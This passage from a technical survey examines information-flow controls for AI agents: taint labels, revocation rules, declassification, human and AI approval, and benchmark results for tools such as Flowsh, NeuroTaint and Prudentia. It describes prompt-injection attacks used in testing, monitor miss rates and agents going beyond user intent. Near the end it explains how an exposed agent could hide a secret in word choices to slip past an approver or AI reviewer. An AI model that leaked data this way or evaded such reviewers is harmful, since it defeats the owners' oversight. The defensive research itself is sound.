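Each λᵢ is the strength of the model's response to a shift in one direction. If the model does not respond in any direction, every λᵢ is zero and so is the measured flow. Štorek and colleagues proved in the proof-checking language Lean that GIF does not understate the true flow for shifts close to zero around one particular prompt. In practice, the software uses random sampling to estimate the sum of the λᵢ, which is an upper limit on GIF, instead of computing each one, so the guarantee is also probabilistic.

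However, secrets differ by more than tiny shifts. Suppose an agent reads a confidential credit file and writes "declined" with a probability of 99.9%, but a different file would have made it write "approved". With two possible words of probability p and 1 − p, every λᵢ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.001 here. GIF therefore measures almost no flow, although the word reveals what was in the file. Xu and colleagues prove that measures of this kind vanish when a model is confident. They found that Qwen3-8B gave a single token more than 99% of the probability in one out of five outputs.

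Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on runs by six open models in three benchmarks, two about prompt injection and one, AgentDAM, about private data leaking during web tasks. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a run with a violation ranks above a run without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Depending on how many top-ranked tokens the test counted, GIF averaged 0.75–0.91 and 0.84–0.92 on the injection benchmarks but only 0.64–0.75 on AgentDAM. An attention measure modelled on RTBAS did worse on AgentDAM, at 0.54–0.57. The scoring also used a list of which tokens were private, which a real system would lack. GIF seems useful for showing a reviewer where to look, but 0.75 is too low to rely on it alone to decide whether a secret may leave.

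Sightline, a tool built by Xu and colleagues, records the model's attention to each input as it produces output, and learns from labelled examples which inputs the model used. It then sets a threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of true flows. With that share at 1%, it removed 44–66% of the false flows, and in an agent it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. But the 1% is an average over calls, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who writes text to fool the tool would break that condition. Even if the condition holds and misses are independent, a 1% miss rate gives an agent that sends fifty messages, each with one true flow, about a 40% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

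Errors matter more here than in the methods that rerun the model. If GIF or Sightline wrongly clears a passage and the software relies on the result, the original message goes out, which the model wrote with the secret in its context.

### Secrets that leave in other words

Under-tainting, the opposite error, leaves data or an agent unmarked even though a secret influenced it. (Zhong and colleagues use the word differently, to mean masking so much that the agent cannot finish its task.) The simplest example is searching outgoing messages for text copied from a secret file, which misses paraphrases and secrets that only affect what the agent decides to do.

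*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool for finding such flows. It first looks for copied text, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral. It also stores labels with the agent's memories, so it can connect a report to a document the agent read days earlier.

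The researchers wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. A baseline modelled on Fides, the system by Costa and colleagues, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The gap was widest where the data had not simply been copied:

| How the data reached the action | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by the baseline |
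|---|---|---|---|
| An exact marker survived | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| The agent copied some of the text | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| The agent reworded it | 85 | 88% | 47% |
| It came from a small part of a long document | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| It only changed the agent's decision | 40 | 93% | 43% |

These figures are weaker evidence about Fides than they seem, because Cai and colleagues used their own version, which looks for known paths from a source tool to an action. The basic design of Fides taints the whole context, so it would not miss a reworded secret within a session. This baseline also raised no alarms, right or wrong, on four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a problem in connecting it to those frameworks than a weakness of labels.

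NeuroTaint also cannot replace a revocation rule, because it examines records after the agent has finished and so can report a leak but not stop it. The benchmark tests tracking of untrusted sources, not secrets. The same methods might work for secrets, since a paraphrased diagnosis and a paraphrased instruction pose similar problems, but the scores do not establish that.

### Whether a one-way rule can use estimates

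In RTBAS, a false alarm makes the user confirm one action unnecessarily, and the screener makes a fresh estimate at the next step. Under a revocation rule, s never falls, so a single false alarm blocks every outward action until the session ends. Suppose an estimator wrongly marks 8% of harmless steps as secret, which is about the false-alarm rate of NeuroTaint per scenario and of the RTBAS judge per case. If the errors are independent, an agent has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of keeping its right to act through ten harmless steps. The effect of a missed secret also lasts until the session ends, because the agent keeps both the secret and its right to act.

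None of these experiments tested a revocation rule, but they suggest that estimates should not set s. The strict rule doesn't need estimates, because it depends on whether a secret entered the context, and exact labels on files or passages can show that. An estimator could still add restrictions, as a password scanner does, if the owner accepts the false alarms. But the proof would no longer hold if an estimator were used to remove restrictions.

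Secure multi-execution, an older technique that Siddiqui and colleagues compare with their own method, avoids both the estimate and the leak that comes from the choice of label. It runs a program once for each level of secrecy and gives each run only the data allowed at its level. For the building project, one copy of the agent would read the nine public files and email the supplier, and another would read all ten and report only to the user. The email would go out whatever the secret file contained, so neither its text nor its arrival would reveal anything about the secret. However, the company would pay for two runs, and the public copy might tell the supplier that the project is on schedule when, according to a secret memo, it is three months late.

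## What the rule costs in completed work

Few owners will run a second copy of every agent. Without one, an agent can't send anything after it reads secret data, and how much work the rule prevents depends largely on whether the agent still had something to send.

### Reordering a task

A revocation rule doesn't affect tasks that need no secret, provided the data is labeled correctly and the agent doesn't open a secret file by accident. In some tasks that do need a secret, the agent can finish its outward actions before reading it. For example, an agent that compares a confidential design with published research can download the research first. Other tasks require the agent to act on the secret's contents, and the rule has to block those.

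Suppose a building firm asks an agent to look up a client's address in the public company register, read the firm's confidential contract with a subcontractor, and email the client to confirm the address. The register check is itself an outward action, because the register's operator sees the request. The email has to come after the register check, which leaves three possible orders. Under the secret-only trigger they turn out as follows:

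| Order of steps | Register | Contract | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, register, email | Refused | Read | Refused |
| Register, contract, email | Checked | Read | Refused |
| Register, email, contract | Checked | Read | Sent |

Only the last order completes the task. It doesn't weaken secrecy, because the agent chose the order and wrote the email before it saw the contract.

If the client also wants to know the completion date, which is only in the contract, the agent can't send it, whatever order it works in. The agent can still check the register and email the client about the address first, then read the contract and draft a second message with the date for the user to send.

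To choose the right order, an agent has to know the rule and see a file's label before opening it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* tests a similar idea with Prudentia, an agent built on Fides. Prudentia can see in its tool descriptions which calls the policy restricts. Before it reads untrusted data that the software has hidden from it, it is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the data and list the calls it will make afterwards. With GPT-5, a model from 2025, Prudentia completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 57.1% for Fides. With the smaller model o4-mini, planning led Prudentia to take in three to six times as much text as Fides on banking, travel and office tasks.

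Prudentia did best when it could avoid reading the restricted data. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites, it needed no approvals, because it could do either without reading what strangers had written. These experiments restricted untrusted data, not secrets. An agent might avoid reading a secret file in the same way, but only if it can first tell from the label that the file is secret.

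### A scripted test of the secret-only trigger

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) reports the closest direct test of the secret-only trigger. Liu ran fixed sequences of tool calls on real tool servers, with no language model choosing the calls. One control, a session budget, refused every external send after a sensitive read, whatever the message contained.

The budget blocked four of the six legitimate workflows. In three, the script read a secret and then sent an unrelated note. In the fourth, it copied the secret to a private file that was allowed to hold it. A revocation rule that didn't count writing to that file as an outward action would have allowed the copy but still blocked the three notes. The two workflows the budget allowed didn't involve a secret.

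In return, the budget stopped six of eight forbidden operations. The other two succeeded because the secret's label was missing or wrong, so the software did not record the exposure. The budget even stopped a script that already had the secret and wrote it into a message as ordinary text. Controls that checked each call separately allowed that message because the destination was permitted and nothing marked the text as secret.

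Liu chose the six workflows to probe the limits of each control, so the four refusals are not an estimate for real agents. In another scripted set, a similar budget refused only one of 25 legitimate workflows, a meeting summary for a partner after the agent had read a calendar. That budget used the core of *ChainCaps* (2026), a system in which data can lose permissions as it passes between tools but never regain them. Few of those workflows sent anything after reading restricted data, which probably explains most of the difference.

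### How Flowsh labels a command

Kim and colleagues measured completion with a live model using Flowsh, their command shell. Flowsh applies the combined trigger, not the secret-only one, and also checks the recipient. It refuses an unapproved network request only if the command's label is both secret and untrusted and the destination is not a permitted reader.

A shell command can start other programs and open files that its text never mentions, so Flowsh watches what the command does instead of trying to predict it:

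1. Flowsh starts the command in a sandbox and gives it the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file the command opens, and a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, records every site it contacts. Flowsh joins their labels to the command's label.
3. Before the proxy forwards a network request, it checks the label the command has acquired so far. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy doesn't send it.
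4. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks them against the final label and applies or discards them all together.
5. The command's output and the files it changed receive the final label.

For a command c, the label is:

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

Each of the last two terms is the join of the labels of everything in the group. The arguments matter when the agent inserts data that the software has hidden from it. Flowsh can check file changes at the end because it can still discard them, but it can't recall a sent message.

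This method over-taints within a command. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and if the command opens a secret file last, that file also taints the files the command wrote earlier. If the monitor may have missed a file, Flowsh gives the command the most restrictive label. But taint reaches a later command only if the agent has seen the first command's output, the later command uses that output, or the later command opens a file the first one changed.

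### The defences Flowsh competed with

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three sandboxes whose limits do not depend on what the agent reads:

- The lax sandbox allows every file and network operation.
- The standard sandbox combines two Claude Code configurations. It protects critical configuration files and limits network access to common sites such as GitHub.
- The strict sandbox forbids all file writes and lets commands contact only package repositories, the sites that distribute software components.

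A fourth alternative, naive control, tracks labels for the agent but doesn't track what happens inside the shell. It treats all shell output as secret and untrusted, and it requires approval for every shell command. Without approvals, the agent can't use the shell even before it has read anything secret. The results for naive control therefore show the work lost by not knowing what a command does, rather than the work lost to a revocation rule.

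The researchers wrote 17 knowledge tasks, such as planning a week from chat messages or fixing a software bug and proposing the change on GitHub, and ran them in a mock company with simulated email, chat and websites. Fourteen of these tasks involved secret data. The researchers also used the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. They labelled the files in that benchmark trusted and public, so it is a weak test of how much protecting secrets reduces completed work. Under each defence, the model GPT-6.2 Sol attempted every task three times, for a total of 51 runs on the knowledge tasks and 267 on Terminal-Bench.

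For the security test, the researchers built 19 attacks on the knowledge tasks. Eleven tried to overwrite a protected file, and eight tried to send secret data to the attacker. Once the planted text reached the model, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists prompt injection.

### Completion without approvals

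With nobody available to approve anything, the defences performed as follows:

| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Naive control | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

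The attack totals differ because Kim and colleagues left out runs in which the planted text never reached the model.

Flowsh completed more work than either of the other defences that stopped every attack. It scored 35.3 percentage points lower than the lax sandbox on the knowledge tasks and 16.1 lower on Terminal-Bench. The standard sandbox did better than Flowsh on both sets, and all three of its failures against attackers were runs of the same attack, which overwrote a code editor's settings file. An owner who could block that attack might prefer the standard sandbox, though it doesn't track secrets and so couldn't stop an agent from posting one to a site it allows.

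Kim and colleagues then repeated the tasks with an ideal approver, who refused any call that the attacker had influenced and allowed everything else. Each defence requested approval for every call it could not guarantee was safe. Flowsh completed 88.2% of the knowledge tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench, while the lax sandbox completed 96.1% and 77.5%. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed knowledge task and 0.4 per completed Terminal-Bench task, compared with 6.7 and 9.7 for the lax sandbox and 1.8 and 9.4 for naive control. In 39 of the 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself. A real approver, unlike the ideal one, would make mistakes.

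Some of the lost work had little to do with labels. Under the ideal approver, Flowsh completed 26 fewer Terminal-Bench runs than the lax sandbox. It failed 21 runs because of a limit in the prototype, which ends every program a command has started when the command finishes, so the agent couldn't leave a server running. On the knowledge tasks, all six failures came from the agent's own behaviour. In some, it didn't follow a necessary link in an untrusted bug report. In others, it restricted the network access of downloaded software, which then couldn't work.

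Completed runs also took 17–34% longer under Flowsh than under the lax sandbox, and the models processed 17–55% more text. Each shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, mostly because Flowsh had to work out which files the command had read and look up their labels. Full runs slowed down much less than individual calls because the model spends most of a run generating text.

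### What happens to tasks that involve secrets

The knowledge tasks show large differences in Flowsh's cost, depending on what the agent had to read:

| Data the task required | Completed with approvals | Completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public only | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted only, some of it secret | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Public only, some of it untrusted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
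| Some secret and some untrusted | 21 of 27 (77.8%) | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |

All 15 runs that Flowsh lost without an approver came from tasks that involved both secret and untrusted data. In 18 of the 21 failures on those tasks, Flowsh had refused a network request or another tool call that needed approval. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents completed 33.2% of AgentDojo tasks under the Fides policy, which refuses consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the context. They completed 62.5% under a policy based on where each call's arguments came from.

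The perfect score on trusted, secret data came under Flowsh's policy, which let an agent that had read only trusted data send secrets to any site. This is a form of robust declassification, which releases a secret only when untrusted input could not have influenced the decision. The secret-only trigger would forbid that sending, so the score doesn't measure how much work an agent would complete under it. Kim and colleagues point out that removing the permission would also catch leaks the model causes by itself. They add that it might reduce completion, but they didn't measure by how much.

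Their figures allow a rough range for completion under the rule. Nine of the 51 runs involved no secret data, and Flowsh completed all nine without approvals. If removing the permission stopped every run that did involve a secret, completion would fall from 30 runs (58.8%) to 9 (17.6%). If none of the 30 successful runs relied on the permission, completion would stay at 58.8%. A plain secret-only rule would probably land nearer the bottom of that range, because several of the tasks on trusted data end with the agent posting to a chat, scheduling a meeting or proposing a code change based on what it has read. Those steps can't be moved before the reading. More runs would finish under a rule that checked each recipient.

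### Blocked tool combinations in DSCC

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), a system that revokes an agent's whole session. Before a session starts, the DSCC combines the security policies of all the tools the agent has asked for and rejects the set if they conflict. During the session, it records the highest classification the agent has read, which can't be lowered, and keeps a flag that forbids external transmission, which can't be cleared once set.

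In one walkthrough, an agent reads public documents, queries employee salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The salary query succeeds and sets the flag, but the attempted upload ends the session, and the agent cannot call any tool again. DSCC therefore revokes the right to act when the agent attempts an outward action, not when it reads secret data. An agent that tries to send even a harmless note after such a read cannot finish its internal work, which it could do under a rule that removes only outward actions.

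The researchers did not measure how many tasks agents complete under DSCC. Instead, they took a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and counted how many combinations of policies the first phase would reject:

| Mode | Pairs blocked, out of 120 | Triples blocked, out of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 95 (79.2%) | 535 (95.5%) |
| Taint | 51 (42.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

Clearance mode, the default, requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data that any tool in the session handles. It rejects the combination of a confidential file reader and an internal planning tool, even though neither can send data out. Taint mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that can send it out, so it is closer to a revocation rule.

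These percentages give every possible pair the same weight, however often agents use it, so they don't measure the share of tasks that would fail. If 95 of a company's 100 tasks only read and edit internal files, and the other five upload database records to an outside service, taint mode would block those five, whatever share of the possible pairs it rejects.

The percentages also depend on the catalogue, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 16 policies keep data inside the organisation. Taint mode allows all 66 pairs among them and the three pairs among the policies for public tools that send data out, and it blocks every other pair. With 24 internal policies instead of 12, the same rules would block 99 of 378 pairs, or 26%, although DSCC would be no less strict.

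Blocking a combination of tools may also block work that an agent could do safely. The building firm's task needs a web client, a file reader and an email tool. DSCC would reject that set in both modes, even though the agent could check the register, email the client and only then read the contract without revealing anything secret. In this catalogue, the email policy conflicts with every other policy, so the agent couldn't check the register and send the email in the same session. The first phase would also reject the researchers' example of a harmless session, in which an agent queries a shareable product catalogue and posts a summary to the messaging service Slack, because the database tool is classed as confidential whatever it reads. The walkthroughs therefore show what the second phase does on its own.

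Schneider and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that an administrator can correct a policy that blocks too much but can't undo a leak. They also suggest splitting long workflows into shorter ones and checking each separately. The building firm could use one session to check the register, a second to email the client and a third to read the contract. The address is public, so the first session can pass it to the second. But splitting the work doesn't release the completion date, because the date must keep its secret label when it passes between sessions.

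## Declassification and human approval

If the building firm still wants its client to have the completion date, someone at the firm must authorise an exception to the revocation rule. The usual exception is declassification, a deliberate, authorised lowering of a confidentiality label. Once a system allows declassification, the proof for the secret-only trigger no longer holds in full, because outsiders learn something that depends on the secret. How much they learn depends on how narrowly the firm defines the exception and how carefully someone checks each request.

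### What a release has to specify

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort release policies by four questions: what information is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. "Where" includes the security levels that the information may move between, so it covers the choice of recipient. The firm's policy might let the client have only the completion date, once both sides have signed the contract and if the project manager agrees.

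The "what" part has a precise form that resembles non-interference. Let x be the contract, f(x) the part that the firm is willing to release, and out(x) everything that outsiders see. The agent reveals no more than f(x) if, for any two possible contracts x and x′:

if f(x) = f(x′), then out(x) = out(x′)

Here f picks out the completion date, so two contracts with the same date but different prices must look identical from outside. If the firm releases nothing, f has the same value for every contract, and the condition becomes ordinary non-interference.

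A declassification policy can fail if it limits what information is released but not who chooses that information. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. An attacker who can pick the digits can choose different ones each time and have all 16 after four purchases, even though each release was within the four-digit limit.

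### Endorsement

Declassification is easy to confuse with endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement changes only the integrity label. If the project manager endorses an email from the client, the agent may treat the requests in it as reliable, but the contract stays as secret as before.

Under the secret-only trigger, endorsement therefore makes no difference to an agent that has read secret data. Under the combined trigger, an agent that opened both the email and the contract could still take outward actions if the manager had endorsed the email or declassified the contract beforehand.

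### Robust declassification

*Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) calls a release robust if an attacker can affect neither whether information is released nor which information it is. Its example is a one-line program that copies a secret, z, into a public variable if a condition, x, is true. An attacker who can set x decides whether the release happens, and one who can change z, perhaps by having a different secret copied into it, decides what the program releases. When releases are robust, an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches it, so a designer can judge the releases by what happens when nobody attacks.

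Suppose the project manager asks the agent to send the client the completion date. The agent finds the client's address in the firm's records, reads the contract and writes the email. Robust declassification permits this release because only the manager and the firm's documents influenced it.

Now suppose the agent first opens a message from a stranger, which gives a new address for the client and asks for the whole contract. The stranger could influence whether the email goes out, what it contains and who receives it, so the principle forbids the release. Software that enforces the principle with labels would also block the release if the message were a harmless newsletter, because the label records only that the agent has read something untrusted.

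Microsoft's *Information-flow control* includes a working policy of this kind for posting to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program:

1. If the agent has read only trusted content, the software allows the message.
2. Otherwise, if every member of the channel may already read the content, it allows the message, because there is nothing to declassify.
3. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the members who would gain access.

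The first step also allows releases that the agent makes by mistake. The API key that ended up on GitHub came from the user's own file, so a policy like this would have allowed its release if the software treated that file as trusted. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is not a complete test of whether a release is safe.

### Four ways back from revocation

A strict revocation rule has no way back within a session. A looser system could let the exposed agent send the completion date in any of four ways:

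| Way back | What the manager decides | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the data's label | The contract is no longer secret | Send any part of it to anyone |
| Approve one action | This email may go to the client | Send that email once |
| Approve one recipient | The client may receive what this agent has read | Send the client any number of messages in this session |
| Give a standing permission | The client may always have the completion date | Send the date to the client in any session until someone withdraws the permission |

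Lowering the contract's label would not immediately restore the right to act of an agent that had already read it, because s still records the old label. The software would have to recalculate s from the current labels of everything in the context. If the agent had also read a secret budget, s would still be secret. The other three methods do not change s and instead make an exception to the check before an action.

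Real systems mix these methods. In Flowsh, a shell built by Kim and colleagues, each network approval lets one command send data with one label to one site. This is narrower than approving the site for the session, but the command can send the site more than one request.

Lowering a label has the widest effect because the new label applies to everyone who uses the data later. Suppose the manager marks the contract public so that the agent can email the client. Reading public data never raises s, so any agent can now open the contract without losing any of its outward actions. An agent might then answer a rival subcontractor who asks what the firm pays. Agents may also write summaries of the contract, which the software will label public too. If the manager later restores the secret label, the summaries stay public, and the firm has no control over anything already sent.

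Adding the client to the contract's list of permitted readers keeps the rival out, but it also lets the agent tell the client the subcontractor's prices. It would be safer for the manager to put the date in a separate note and release only that. An agent could then answer the client without opening the contract.

### Stored permissions in GAAP

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), which relies on standing permissions. Each permission allows or denies sharing one item of private data with one outside party, such as a passport number with an airline. GAAP tracks each item and checks its recipient, so an agent that reads private data does not lose all its outward actions at once.

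The list of permissions starts empty. When the agent first tries to send the passport number to the airline, GAAP pauses it and prompts the user for a decision. GAAP then stores the answer and applies it to later tasks. The user can also allow a release just once, or withdraw a permission later.

GAAP also logs what data each party has received, because a party may later send that data back. Suppose the agent checks the user in for a flight, and the user later asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may repeat the user's passport number. GAAP sees in its log that the airline has the number, so it marks the confirmation as possibly containing it and checks whether the friend is allowed to receive it. A user asked only whether to share "the confirmation" might not have thought of the passport number.

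Stored answers cut the average number of requests per task from 3.8 to 1.5 over 100 tasks. But 80 of those tasks were variations on the other 20, which gave GAAP many chances to reuse an answer, so people with more varied work would probably see a smaller reduction. In a separate test, Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none of them got private data to a party the user had not approved. However, GAAP was much slower than an unprotected agent, averaging 188 seconds per task on two benchmarks compared with 28.

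These releases are not robust in the sense of Myers and colleagues, because GAAP doesn't check whether untrusted text prompted them. For example, a user might let an online marketplace have a phone number for deliveries. If GAAP treats the marketplace as a single party, that permission would also cover posting the number in a public review there, which a planted instruction could make the agent do. Stanley and colleagues state that GAAP protects confidentiality but not integrity, and that other systems could add the missing check.

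### Counting approvals with Prudentia

A system that asks for permission can finish more tasks than one that simply refuses, so a completion rate means little without the number of requests behind it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the paper that introduced Prudentia, proposes two measures. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run, τ, that break the policy and so need a person's approval. Over n tasks:

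- The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k, the task completion rate under at most k interventions, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and three approvals, and fails the fourth after five requests. Its load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, and its TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@3 is 75%. The five requests in the failed task don't count toward the load. The researchers reason that a user would soon give up on an agent making no progress, but leaving these requests out means that the load understates how often an agent interrupts people.

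Prudentia enforces the same policy as Fides. This policy is looser than a strict revocation rule because it lets an agent send data if the agent has read only trusted content or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. When Prudentia needs untrusted content that the software has hidden from it, it can ask the user to endorse the content, or it can read the content without endorsement and request approval for later actions one by one.

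The researchers give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action that the policy restricts. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, that one decision lets the agent do everything on the list. An agent that only has to report what an email says needs neither endorsement nor approval.

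They considered offering declassification in the same way but decided against it. They argue that whether it is appropriate to release private information often depends heavily on the situation, and that approving a particular tool call accounts for this better than lowering the label generally.

Endorsement can have much the same effect, however. It keeps the context trusted, and Prudentia's policy lets an agent in a trusted context send private data to people who are not on the data's list of readers. If the seventh item on the endorsed list were "send the budget to our new supplier", the agent could send it without asking again. The user would have authorised that release by judging the email trustworthy, perhaps without having read that item.

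With GPT-5, the four agents in the study performed as follows on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Completed with any number | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic agent with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
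| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two rows show the effect of labels alone. The agent did the same work, but the labels let the software identify about a fifth of its requests as unnecessary. Prudentia needed far fewer approvals because it took the policy into account when planning, and one approval was enough for nearly every task it could do.

Prudentia's advantage over Fides depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia had about half the load of Fides (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks overall. With GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, Prudentia had about three times the load of Fides (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approvals.

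The researchers ran 84 test cases from WASP, the benchmark of simulated websites, with each of four models. Planted instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, and it needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals on average. Prudentia was never diverted and needed no approvals, and it completed at least as many of the users' tasks as the basic agent with every model on both sites. But none of those tasks depended on what strangers had written, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that do.

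All these results assume that the user always decides correctly. The researchers counted the approvals in runs without attacks, and assumed that a user would grant each one and stop any action caused by an attacker.

### The case for asking a person

A person asked to approve an action may know relevant facts that the data's labels don't record. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. After the agent reads both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software asks for Alex's approval before sending anything to Marco. Alex may know that the figures were published an hour ago, or that Marco has just joined the sales team. A strict revocation rule would block the reply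 in either case.

Approving an email is also easier to judge than lowering a label, because the approver can see the message and the recipient instead of having to imagine every later use of the data. Approvals let Flowsh complete many more of its knowledge tasks, but only with an ideal approver. How much of that gain an owner would get safely depends on how close real people come to that ideal.

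### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve roughly 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Kim and colleagues cite this figure, which Anthropic gives without a sample size. The same source describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97% in August 2026.

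A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of requests. The August article includes a better test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

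The testers had little to lose in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the result when it made automatic review the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

The decline over a session supports designs such as Prudentia that ask less often. But a catch rate of 17% near the start suggests that asking less often won't be enough, and that the form of the question also matters. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may give people more to disagree with, but the gap shows that they don't approve everything they see. A request that names the people who would gain access, like Microsoft's, might get more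 attention than a raw command, though none of these studies tests that.

Tired users also write standing permissions that are far too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

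*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This way of supervising may work well for code, which a developer can correct afterwards, but it protects secrets poorly because interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

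### AI reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. When given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 937, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the AI reviewer had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding these testers to the AI reviewer would have made almost no difference.

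The reviewer does worse on some real cases. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which its own employees' agents had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data. In return, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite a project's history.

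Outside organizations ran later tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the reviewer, so the reviewer could have made little difference in that test.

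The reviewer is better suited to catching some leaks than others. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes the tools' results so that planted instructions cannot reach the reviewer. The reviewer can therefore detect that an agent opened a contract and then emailed an outsider, but it cannot compare the email with the contract because it never receives the contract's contents. The current version also checks whether code is going to a public or a private project, which might have stopped the API key from reaching GitHub.

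Anthropic puts sending code or credentials to an outside destination in a category that this reviewer should never approve. A user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer can still miss such an action, so this safeguard is weaker than a revocation rule, which blocks the action without having to recognise the secret.

### What an approver cannot see

Even an attentive approver can miss a secret hidden in a harmless-looking message. Suppose the agent has the subcontractor's price in its context when it writes an email to the client. The project manager reads the email, finds only the completion date in it and approves it. If the email has ten places where two wordings are equally natural, such as "finish" or "complete", the agent can hide 10 bits in it, enough to pick out one price from about a thousand. An accomplice who knows the code can then read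 the price. An AI reviewer that judges the same text can miss the hidden price too.

Sabelfeld and Sands list a principle, non-occlusion, that rules this out by requiring that a permitted release not mask other leaks. The email fails the condition given earlier because two contracts with the same completion date and different prices have the same f(x), but outsiders could see differently worded emails.

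To meet the condition, the manager has to control the visible facts in a message and also prevent the exposed agent from choosing its wording or timing. For example, ordinary software could copy the date from a fixed field of the contract into a standard sentence, and the manager could decide when to send it.

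## Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

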